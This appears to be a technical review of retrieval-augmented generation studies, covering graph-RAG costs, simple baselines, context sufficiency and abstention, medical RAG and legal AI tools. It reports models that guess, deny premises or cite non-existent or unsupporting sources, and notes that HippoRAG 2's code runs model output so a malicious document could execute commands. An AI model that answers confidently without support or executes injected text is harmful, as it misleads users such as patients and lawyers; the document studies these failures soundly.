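|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 77.4% | 69% | 237,000 |
| Repeated documents removed | 81.0% | 74.7% | 63% | 192,000 |
| Also sends several queries at once | 88.0% | 76.1% | 62% | 197,000 |
| Also returns only unseen documents | 86.0% | 71.6% | 61% | 286,000 |
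| Does both | 94.4% | 71.1% | 54% | 220,000 |

The last version found nearly all the right entities but gave the worst answers, so measuring only the search would have led to the wrong choice. By its final step, it had 219 documents in the prompt, about 128,000 tokens. The version that returned unseen documents but sent one query at a time had 87 documents. Chen and colleagues think an agent filters out much of the useless text when it reads each result before searching again.

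### Entities that arrived and went unused

The search-plus-graph pipeline on its most generous setting had the widest gap between retrieval and answers, with 83.5% of the right entities reaching the model and 47.9% appearing in its answers. Many questions have several right answers, and Wu and colleagues' average of 2.61 per question gives about 284 in all. The prompts contained 237 of these, so the search missed 47. The answers included 136, so the model left out another 101 that were in its prompts.

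The graph contributed little. Ordinary document search supplied 210 of the 237 entities, and the other 27 came only through the graph. The model used five of those 27 according to the paper's table, but none according to its text. Widening the graph search from the narrowest setting raised the share of correct entities in the prompt from 77.5% to 83.5%, but the share in the answers stayed at about 48%.

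Chen and colleagues' first explanation for the unused entities is their position in the prompt. The model used 85.5% of the right entities in the first tenth of the prompt, only 26.3% of those between 30% and 40% of the way through, and none that ranked below 50th. That looks like the "lost in the middle" effect, but the test can't separate position from relevance, because the search puts its best matches first and entities further down also tended to match the question less well. Shuffling the same documents would have separated the two effects.

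Two examples suggest that part of the gap comes from how the benchmark scores answers. The question about swollen gums has 21 accepted diseases, 18 of which were in the prompt. The model gave four, periodontitis and three forms of gingivitis. It left out subtypes such as "suppurative periapical periodontitis", even though three subtypes ranked above plain periodontitis. A dentist might well have given the same answer. Another question asked for "an" experimental drug of a certain type that researchers had studied for high blood pressure. All 14 accepted drugs were in the prompt, and the model gave one, which matched the singular wording.

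The instructions probably matter too. Chen and colleagues told the one-tool agent to return a ranked list of relevant entities rather than try to answer the question directly. It found 83.8% of the correct entities, and its answers included 77.4% of all the correct ones. The 35-point gap therefore applies to one setting of one pipeline with a 2025 model, and isn't a general estimate of how much supplied text models fail to use.

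These figures don't measure hallucination. An entity missing from an answer is an omission, and the study did not check whether the answers contained statements that the documents don't support. Chen and colleagues leave faithfulness to future work. A pipeline with a higher score might therefore hallucinate more or less than the others.

### What a graph costs to build

Chen and colleagues started with an existing graph, but most organisations would have to pay for a model to extract one. In *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted that expense together with the cost of answering. Their system, EffiRAG, uses a model to extract entities and relations from each chunk once, and skips the community reports that Microsoft's GraphRAG generates. Each extracted item keeps a link to its chunk. When a user asks a question, the system uses the graph to help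 find chunks, and the answering model receives the original text alongside the extracted relations.

The test had 120 questions that a language model wrote about 20 documents on farming, computing, law and mixed subjects. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, answered them. GPT-4o mini compared EffiRAG's answer with each rival's twice, reversing the order the second time. A preference counted only if it was the same both times.

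| System | Cost of building and 120 answers | Judge preferred EffiRAG | Judge preferred this system | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffiRAG | $0.408 | | | |
| LightRAG | $0.952 | 93 | 7 | 20 |
| PathRAG, another graph method | $0.954 | 39 | 26 | 55 |
| EffiRAG with a graph built without a language model | $0.226 | 44 | 26 | 50 |
| Keyword and embedding search combined | $0.145 | 43 | 21 | 56 |
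| Plain RAG | $0.139 | 58 | 15 | 47 |

The judge clearly preferred EffiRAG to LightRAG, which cost more than twice as much. Plain RAG cost about a third as much as EffiRAG, and the judge had no consistent preference between those two on nearly 40% of the questions. Plain RAG also lost to EffiRAG by less than LightRAG did, which suggests that LightRAG was worse than plain RAG here at seven times the cost, though Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two directly.

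These preferences deserve some suspicion. Zhang and colleagues asked the judge to consider correctness, relevance and completeness, but they don't mention giving it a reference answer, and without one a judge can't easily tell a well-written invention from a fact. Answer length also affected the results. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, EffiRAG scored 0.858 against LightRAG overall, but 0.682 on questions where the two answers had similar lengths. On 300 other questions with known answers, EffiRAG got 46.0% exactly right, about the same as HippoRAG2's 44.7%.

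Zhang and colleagues also varied how much text EffiRAG could put in its prompt, and compared its answers with ones written from the "full context". EffiRAG's answers won 21% of the comparisons with about 1,200 tokens and 37.5% with about 3,100, so the full context did better unless a large share of the rest were ties. The paper doesn't define "full context", which could mean all the documents or everything the search had found. The whole collection was only 68 chunks, which would almost certainly have fitted in a prompt. The cost comparison omits the obvious alternative, a cached template containing all 20 documents.

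These costs are all small, but they grow with the collection. EffiRAG costs about a fifth of a cent more per question than plain RAG. With up to 20 documents per subject instead of five, and the same number of questions, LightRAG cost $14.61 and a version of EffiRAG that skips unpromising chunks cost $3.24.

In *RAGU*, Komarov, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026) estimate that Microsoft's method costs about $0.10 per document, or $10,000 for 100,000 documents. This rough calculation, from a team with a competing system, assumes 40,000 tokens per document at GPT-4o's input price of $2.50 per million. It leaves out output tokens, which cost four times as much. But GPT-4o is an old and expensive choice. The same 40,000 tokens would cost $0.004 at GPT-6 Luna's input price of $0.10 per million, though Luna would have to extract relations well enough.

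Building the index also takes time. In *E²GraphRAG*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, to index whole novels and then answer questions about them. GraphRAG took nearly four hours to index each novel, and its local search answered 43.3% of the questions correctly. RAPTOR, which builds a tree of summaries, took 47 minutes and scored 37.3%. Their own system, which finds entities with conventional language-processing software instead of a language model, took 23 minutes and scored 45.6%.

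Prosvirnin, Kuznetsov and Jin (2026) point out in *ContextRAG* that a graph has to be rebuilt whenever the documents, the way of cutting them or the extraction model changes. When they tried to run a graph system called HiRAG on 20 tasks, it made 870 model calls and used 3.5 million tokens over ten hours, then failed while building the graph. Their comparison of 23 million tokens for HiRAG with 22,000 for their own method extrapolates from that failed run, so it shows how many tokens such a build can use but not which system answers better.

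### Simple pipelines as opponents

A complicated system can look good because its designers compared it with a careless version of the simple one. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) made one small improvement to plain RAG by putting the retrieved passages back in the order in which they appear in the document. They compared this with RAPTOR and with ReadAgent, in which a model divides a document into pages, briefly summarizes each, and uses the summaries to choose pages to reread. GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions about long documents, averaging 184,000 tokens, and short documents of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens.

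| Method | Long documents, up to 30,000 tokens retrieved | Short documents, up to 8,000 tokens retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in document order | 93.1% | 90.4% |
| Passages in order of similarity | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| RAPTOR | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| ReadAgent (sets its own length) | 90.3% | 87.4% |
| Whole document | not tested | 91.2% |

ReadAgent used 86,000 tokens per question on the long documents, nearly three times as many as the simple method that beat it. RAPTOR did worse than the plain search that Laitenberger and colleagues made by removing RAPTOR's summaries. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that removing the original text hurt most. When they took the source chunks out of their system, the judge preferred the intact version in 195 of 240 comparisons.

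The short documents give the clearest evidence that order matters. They averaged 5,800 tokens, so a search that could return 8,000 tokens retrieved nearly all the text of most of them. The pipeline scored 85.9% with the passages sorted by similarity and 90.4% with them in their original order, close to the score for the whole document. With only 1,500 tokens from the long documents, restoring the order made no difference, because a few scattered passages have little order to restore.

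Giving the model the whole document worked best when the document was short. With long documents, accuracy stopped rising at around 30,000 tokens for GPT-4o and around 10,000 for GPT-4o mini. Newer models probably level off at a higher token count. Laitenberger and colleagues tested questions about a single document and caution that the result may not hold for questions that span several.

Another way to test whether complexity helps is to have a computer search for the best pipeline. *RAGSmith* describes a search over 46,080 possible combinations of techniques, including several ways to reword the question, search, rerank, shorten passages and revise the answer. A genetic algorithm repeatedly kept and mixed the best combinations, testing about 100 for each of six subjects. Each subject had its own 100 questions on Wikipedia articles.

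The best combinations beat plain RAG by 3.8% on average, raising a combined score for search and answers from 0.853 to 0.886. The gain was 6.9% for computer science and 1.2% for the defence industry. Search improved about twice as much as answers, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that better coverage only partly carries over to the answers. The winning combination for every subject included embedding search and a final step in which the model criticises and revises its draft. No winner used graph search, although it was available, and none shortened the passages.

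Even 3.8% may make the winners look better than they are. The paper doesn't mention a separate set of questions for the final comparison, and the best result of 100 attempts on the same questions will be partly due to luck. The retrieval scores for the law and medicine winners are also identical to three decimals, which looks like a copying error. Each collection had only 65,000 to 107,000 tokens, less than half as many as the three machine manuals, so any of them could have fit whole in a prompt, and search may not have been needed.

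### What someone has to look after

None of these studies measured the hours people spend on a pipeline, which are part of its running cost. The comparison below assumes a collection small enough for a fixed template.

| Task | Retrieval pipeline | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Turn every file into clean text, with its tables and scans | The same, but the text is short enough for someone to proofread |
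| Chunking | Decide where to cut, and again when a new kind of document arrives | None |
| Updating | Replace the changed chunks, their embeddings, any notes and any graph entries | Replace the text, and let the cache refill |
| Access rights | Filter the results by who is asking | Keep one template for each group of readers |
| Tuning | Choose chunk size, search method, k and reranker | Adjust the wording and order |
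| Testing | Test the search and the answers separately | Test the answers |

If the company raises the part-time share in section 4.6 on 1 June, someone using a template pastes in the new section. With a search index, software has to add the new chunk and delete the old one. If the old chunk remains, a question about leave may retrieve both versions.

Access rights are easy to overlook in a trial and awkward to add later. If only managers may read the salary bands, a search system must label every chunk and filter by those labels before passing any text to the model. A graph makes this harder because a community report can combine facts from open and restricted documents, and filtering the original files won't remove the restricted facts from the report. Separate templates for staff and managers, with the salary bands only in the managers' version, are a crude solution that becomes unworkable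 with two hundred groups.

The software may also need attention. Komarov and colleagues examined the published code of HippoRAG 2, which did well in several graph tests, as of September 2025. The code had no automated tests, and it ran part of the model's output as program code, so a malicious document could in principle make the system execute commands. Komarov and colleagues are promoting a rival system, but they give the file and line for each complaint, so their claims are easy to check. They accept that such choices are reasonable in code written to reproduce a paper's experiments.

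Testing grows more than any other task with each added stage. After a change to a template, a team reruns its questions and counts the wrong answers, but with a pipeline it also has to check that the search finds the passages each question requires. It has to repeat both tests after changing the embedding model, the chunk size, the reranker or the answering model, since a setting that suited one may not suit another. In Laitenberger and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini did best with 10,000 retrieved tokens and GPT-4o with 30,000, so even moving to a better model in the same family would have meant choosing again how much text to retrieve.

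## When the retrieved passages do not contain the answer: Google's tests and a medical study

Even a well-tuned search will sometimes retrieve passages that don't contain enough information to answer the question. The error formula covers these cases with the term P(wrong | insufficient), for which the examples so far have used invented values. Joren and colleagues, a team mostly at Google, measured this probability. They sorted questions by whether the retrieved text was sufficient, then counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each group.

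### How a model sorts the questions

People first labelled whether the passages for each of 115 deliberately hard questions were sufficient to answer it. The passages often mention the right names but don't give the answer. The team then gave the same task to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, with a prompt that contains the question and the passages but no reference answer. The model has to list the smaller questions it would need to settle, including any arithmetic and hidden assumptions, and answer each one. It then has to write an explanation and output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

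The prompt includes one worked example, which asks when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the passage, the British Railways Board published the book and operated from 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, two of the researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), give an example labeled 0, which asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. The passage explains what a 404 error is and why it occurs, but it doesn't mention a laboratory.

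The model matched the human labels on 107 of the 115 examples, or 93%. Its precision and recall were equal, so it must have labeled four insufficient texts as sufficient and four sufficient ones as insufficient. Without the worked example, agreement fell to 87%. Checking whether the known answer appears in the passages agreed with the human labels 81% of the time, but a running system has no known answer. Rashtchian and Juan mention that the team improved the prompt along the way. If they did that on the same 115 examples, the 93% is somewhat inflated.

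### Right, wrong and abstained

The table shows how five models answered the 115 questions, split by the human labels into 63 with sufficient text and 52 without. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
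| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 17.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

Claude made 21 errors and GPT-4o made 16. Claude gave 19 of its wrong answers when the text was insufficient, so a better search could have prevented most of them. GPT-4o gave half of its wrong answers when the text was sufficient, so it needs to use the text more accurately. The totals alone don't show this difference. All five models date from 2024, and the groups are so small that one question changes a result by almost two percentage points.

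Joren and colleagues then ran larger tests on three public datasets, including FreshQA, whose questions have answers that change over time. They had the model do the labelling. Supplying documents made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%.

Much of that fall is expected, because retrieval is meant to give a model the text it needs to answer. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model without documents is right to be cautious, and the supplied text was sufficient for 77.4% of those questions. The results when the text is insufficient are more worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that the smaller model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% wrongly when the text was insufficient. The second figure covers only the questions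 on which retrieval had failed, and these are probably harder, so the passages may not account for the whole increase. Still, it is hard to explain a sixfold increase by difficulty alone. The researchers suspect that any text on the subject makes a model more confident.

### Right answers without enough evidence

Models were also right surprisingly often when the text was insufficient. On MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts together, GPT-4o answered 83.4% correctly with sufficient text and 61.4% without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 83.4% and 49.5%. The rates with sufficient text are close to those in the table, but the rates with insufficient text are far higher than the table's, probably because the 115 questions were chosen to be hard and to depend on the passages.

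The obvious explanation is that the models already knew the answers, but many of these successes remained after the team removed every question that a model could answer closed-book. Joren and colleagues went through examples and found several other routes to a right answer:

- Some questions have few possible answers. "Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year?" gives a guesser an even chance.
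- The text may supply one link in a chain while the model supplies another. One passage listed the actresses in a film but not their television roles, which the model had to know already.
- A question may be ambiguous, and the model happens to choose the reading that the graders had in mind.
- The labelling model or the grading model may have made a mistake.

Many of these right answers are hallucinations by the faithfulness standard, because the supplied text doesn't support them. Whether that matters depends on the system. A general assistant helps its user when it fills a gap with a well-known fact. But an assistant for a staff handbook can't reliably fill gaps, because no model learned the company's leave rules in training, so it would be right only by luck.

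### Answering only above a threshold

The simplest remedy is to abstain whenever the label says "insufficient", but on sets like MuSiQue that would discard many right answers. Joren and colleagues instead combine the label with the model's confidence in its own answer. For commercial models, they ask for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each. For open models, they draw 20 answers and ask the model five times whether an answer is correct. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several signals into a probability, then estimates the chance that the answer is wrong:

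$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,c+d\,s)}}$$

Here $c$ is the confidence, $s$ is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if not, and the fitting procedure chooses $a$, $b$ and $d$ to match the known outcomes of past questions. The system answers only if the estimated chance of being right is above a threshold the operator sets. The method doesn't change the answering model, so it works with models that the operator can reach only through a paid service.

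An invented example with 100 questions shows the trade-off. When the retrieved text is sufficient, the model gets 36 of 40 confident answers right and 14 of 20 hesitant ones. When the text is insufficient, it gets 9 of 15 confident answers right and 5 of 25 hesitant ones.

| Answer if the chance of being right is above | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
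| 0.8 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| 0.65 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 59 | 16 | 79% |
| No threshold | 100 | 64 | 36 | 64% |

The strictest setting prevents 32 wrong answers but also loses 28 right ones. Confidence alone would do slightly worse than the combination. Answering only the high-confidence questions would give 55 answers, 82% of them right, while the combination with a 0.65 threshold gives 60 answers, 83% of them right.

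In the real tests, adding the sufficiency label to the confidence score raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10%. Gemma gained the most, over 10% on HotpotQA at the strictest settings. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue, where it got only 18.4% of the questions right and the fitted weight on the sufficiency label was zero.

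To save money, the team used a smaller labelling model that can read only 1,600 tokens at a time, so they split the text into pieces and counted it as sufficient if any single piece was. This may hold the method back, because if the carry-over rule and the part-time rule fell into different pieces, neither piece would count as sufficient, although together they answer the question.

### Why models guess from weak evidence

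A threshold outside the model is needed because the model's own threshold for answering is too low. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Under the usual rule of one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for abstaining. They add that retrieval doesn't change the incentive, since a model that finds nothing useful still scores higher on average by guessing.

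Their proposal is to print a confidence target $t$ in the instructions of existing tests. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right then expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t$ = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and for $t$ = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, which seems to be a slip). Applying these penalties to the invented 100 questions shows how the scoring rule decides which behaviour looks best.

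| Answer if the chance of being right is above | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36 | 32 | 24 |
| 0.65 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 43 | 11 |
| No threshold | 64 | 28 | −44 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the system that answers every question scores highest, although 36 of its answers are wrong. A developer who picks models by the no-penalty column will end up with one that guesses instead of declining to answer.

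This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see if it abstains more. An experiment by Joren and colleagues gives the argument some support. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 MuSiQue questions with passages and correct answers. The model abstained on 11.8% of test questions before this training and on none afterwards, while its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 68.6%.

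When the team replaced a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know", abstention recovered to only about 2% at most, wrong answers rose further, to about 75%, and correct answers fell. The results were similar when the team changed only the answers to questions with insufficient text. This simple method failed, but the training runs were unstable and the model was small, so the result doesn't show that training can't teach abstention.

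### Tests of abstention in 2026

Newer tests include questions that the documents can't answer. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built the test in *DeclineCraft* from the wiki of Minecraft, a video game that keeps adding items. The models could search the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. That version contains answers to 700 of the 1,000 questions. The other 300 concern things that the wiki documented only later.

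One of the 300 questions asks how many armor points a horse gets from copper horse armor. The right answer is four, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text didn't contain the answer and listed the four kinds it did mention, which counts as a correct abstention. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial. The model had no basis for it, because an item missing from an old document may still exist. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without documents, invented a value of eight.

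They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. One search that returned five passages significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40, so the supplied text made models more cautious, the opposite of what Joren and colleagues saw. This may be because Joren and colleagues used questions that have answers and counted abstentions across all of them, whereas in *DeclineCraft* a list of four kinds of armor that leaves out copper is a clue that the text has a gap.

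More elaborate retrieval reduced the gain, since a better search returns text that looks more like an answer, whether or not one exists. When the model could judge its passages and ask for up to two more searches, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Fetching ten passages instead of five also reduced correct abstention, as did adding query rewriting and a reranker, in all 12 models that Thakur and colleagues tried.

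Larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models were better at abstaining. This would be expected if developers select for accuracy, as Kalai and colleagues argue, but it doesn't prove that they do. The result for newer models depends on counting premise denials as failures, while the retrieval results also hold under a more lenient rule.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that search hurts abstention. Their unanswerable questions are of another kind: who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay, or what the capital of Georgia is, without saying whether the state or the country is meant. No document can settle these, and a careful reader can tell from the question alone. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and cut correct abstention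 on the others from 53.6% to 47.7%. (The paper prints an average of 54.7% for abstention without search, but the nine models' figures average 53.6%.)

Most of that drop comes from one model. Hermes3-3B, the weakest of the nine without search, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2% on average. So the harm from search looks small for most models. It also looks larger for ambiguous questions and questions with false premises than for questions about an unknown future. Retrieval may help a model abstain when only the documents show that the question can't be answered, and hurt when the question itself shows this, because then the passages can only distract.

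Google also uses the sufficiency label to decide when to search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, June 2026) describes a product in which a checking model reads the passages and a draft answer, identifies what is missing and starts another search. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system searches again with words such as "rashes".

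On 824 questions that need several steps, the system answered 90.1% correctly even when it had to pick the right collection out of four. The reported gains over standard RAG reach 34% on tests of factual accuracy. Those questions have answers, so the figures don't show how the system behaves when it should refuse to answer. If a patient's notes never mention allergies, the safe reply is that the records don't mention any. Replying "No allergic reactions" would be a premise denial of the kind that Thakur and colleagues found, and it could do harm in a hospital.

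### Two hundred medical questions

Weak passages can also lead a model to give a worse answer than it would have given without them. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. (They are a different team from the one that traced most remaining medical hallucinations to faulty reasoning.) Nine medical students judged the passages and citations, and nine residents or clinical fellows judged the answers.

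The team used 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question had a list of must-have statements, the facts an adequate answer has to include, with 1,924 statements in all. A search over PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines returned 16 passages per question. GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B answered every question with and without the passages, which gave 800 answers. Checking each question's passages against its must-have statements took 30,784 of the study's 80,482 judgments.

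Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained all or part of any fact that an answer needed. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the needed facts. A search for whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

The models chose relevant passages more often than chance, but most of their citations still pointed to text without a needed fact. Of the passages they cited, 41.3% of GPT-4o's and 43.0% of Llama's were relevant, about twice the share among all the passages. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama about a quarter. The search did not supply 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's. The team checked a sample of these and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

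The share of answers with no false statement fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's drop was 12 answers out of 200, and the annotators agreed only moderately on what counts as factual, so the drop may be partly due to chance. But the study found no evidence that the passages reduced hallucination.

The clearest damage was that the answers left out must-have content. The table shows how much of this content each model's answers included, grouped by what happened to the supporting passage.

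| Supporting passage | GPT-4o, no passages | GPT-4o, with passages | Llama, no passages | Llama, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Retrieved, not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

When the search missed a fact, Llama often left it out, even though it had stated the same fact when answering from training. It had limited its answer to what the passages covered. A sufficiency test would not necessarily catch the omission, and a patient can't tell that a fluent answer about a drug is missing a warning.

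### What filtering and rewriting recovered

Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. The first was to rewrite the search query. The model answers without documents, and the system searches with that answer and its reasoning instead of the patient's words, because a passage about the right diagnosis may resemble the reasoning more than the symptoms. The second was to train Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 of the annotators' judgments to filter out useless passages. The filter checks the top 256 results and keeps at most 32. If it keeps none, the model answers without passages.

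They tested both together on 2,374 questions from five medical question sets and on 1,278 published clinical cases from the JAMA journals, all multiple-choice. A revision of the paper added newer models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Question sets: no passages | Plain RAG | With both repairs | Clinical cases: no passages | Plain RAG | With both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
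| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

All nine models in the study scored higher with the repairs than with plain RAG. On the question sets, rewriting alone raised Llama 8B's score 4.8 points above its score with no passages, filtering alone raised it 3.9 points, and the two together raised it 6.6. For the 70B model, rewriting accounted for nearly all of the gain.

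But the gain from retrieval shrinks as the model gets better, and GPT-5.4 showed none. Plain RAG lowered that model's accuracy on the clinical cases by five points, and the repairs only brought it back to within a point of its accuracy without passages. These questions test established medicine, which a strong model has largely learned, so the passages could add little and could still mislead it. Because the tests are multiple-choice and score only accuracy, they can't show whether retrieval made any model better at abstaining.

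Neither repair made the search reliable. On 27 clinical cases annotators checked, the share of relevant passages among the top eight rose from 41.7% to 53.7%, but more than a third of the passages Llama cited were still irrelevant. Rewriting also puts the model's first guess into the search. In one case about a child, the model suspected parvovirus, so the search returned passages on parvovirus, and the prompt contained nothing on the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis.

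A test closer to hospital work used 2,019 dermatology consultations from the Yale New Haven Health System, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. With both repairs, Llama 8B's first diagnosis matched the recorded one 54.7% of the time, 10.5 points more often than without passages. Plain RAG improved on the same baseline by 8.2 points. Dermatologists then reviewed 40 of the cases without knowing which method had produced each list of diagnoses. The lists missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases each with no passages, plain RAG and both repairs.

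## Legal research tools that retrieve real cases and still misstate the law

In the medical study, the search often returned passages without the needed facts. Legal publishers start from a stronger position because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have huge collections of American case law and statutes for their AI tools to search. Lawyers want such tools to work because courts have punished many people for citing cases that a chatbot invented. A public tracker has recorded 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

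Retrieval from a real collection should stop a model from inventing cases. But an answer based on a real case on the right subject can still misstate the law if a later court has overruled the case or it applies only in another state.

### The claims and the questions

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its assistant, Lexis+ AI. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said on a podcast that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw. Neither company published evidence. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the claims with 202 questions. With one exception, they publicly filed the questions before putting them to any tool, so they could not pick the ones that the tools got wrong.

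| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| A particular court or a recent change | 70 | Can a private person sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in the Eighth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case saying that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
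| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research both search cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only articles on legal practice by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the team asked GPT-4 the same questions closed-book, with instructions to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The team ran the tests between March and May 2024, so the results describe versions of these products that are more than two years old.

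The team graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support its key statements. An entirely true answer counted as accurate if the cited sources supported its key statements and incomplete if it cited nothing for them. Refusals also counted as incomplete.

A fourth grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 41 of them (85.4%). Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

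$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned labels at random in the same proportions. The reported kappa of 0.77 implies a $p_e$ of about 0.37. A kappa of 0.77 is good agreement for this kind of task, but the graders still differed on one answer in seven, so a gap of a few points between tools means little.

### What the tools got wrong

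The fifth column below divides the hallucinated answers by the hallucinated and accurate ones together, which leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
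| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% | 175 words |

*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (LLRX, 2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three legal tools hallucinated less often. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4 and hallucinated on 33%, so the difference is a rough estimate of how much Westlaw's retrieval helped. That difference is about 20 questions, and some of it may come from the instruction that discouraged GPT-4 from hedging.

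Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it seldom gave a complete answer. The articles it draws on often don't cover the question. When it did give a complete answer, the answer was wrong or badly sourced almost half the time.

Westlaw's answers were also much longer than the others, and a single error makes a whole answer count as hallucinated. If Lexis+ AI kept the same error rate per word but wrote 350 words instead of 219, its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to 1 − 0.83^(350/219), or about 26%. On that rough assumption, length explains about half the gap between the two tools. The longer answers are still no safer to rely on, since a lawyer has to check every statement in them.

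### Real citations that don't support the answer

Magesh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination, incorrect answers and misgrounded ones. If a user asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "no" is incorrect. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona* is correct but misgrounded, because *Miranda* is about police warnings, not marriage. The right citation is *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

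Anyone can catch an invented case by looking it up, but a misgrounded answer links to a real case, often on a related subject. To catch the error, the reader has to find the relevant passage, work out whether it gives the court's decision or only one side's argument, and check whether a later court changed the rule. A lawyer in a hurry may skip these checks once the link opens.

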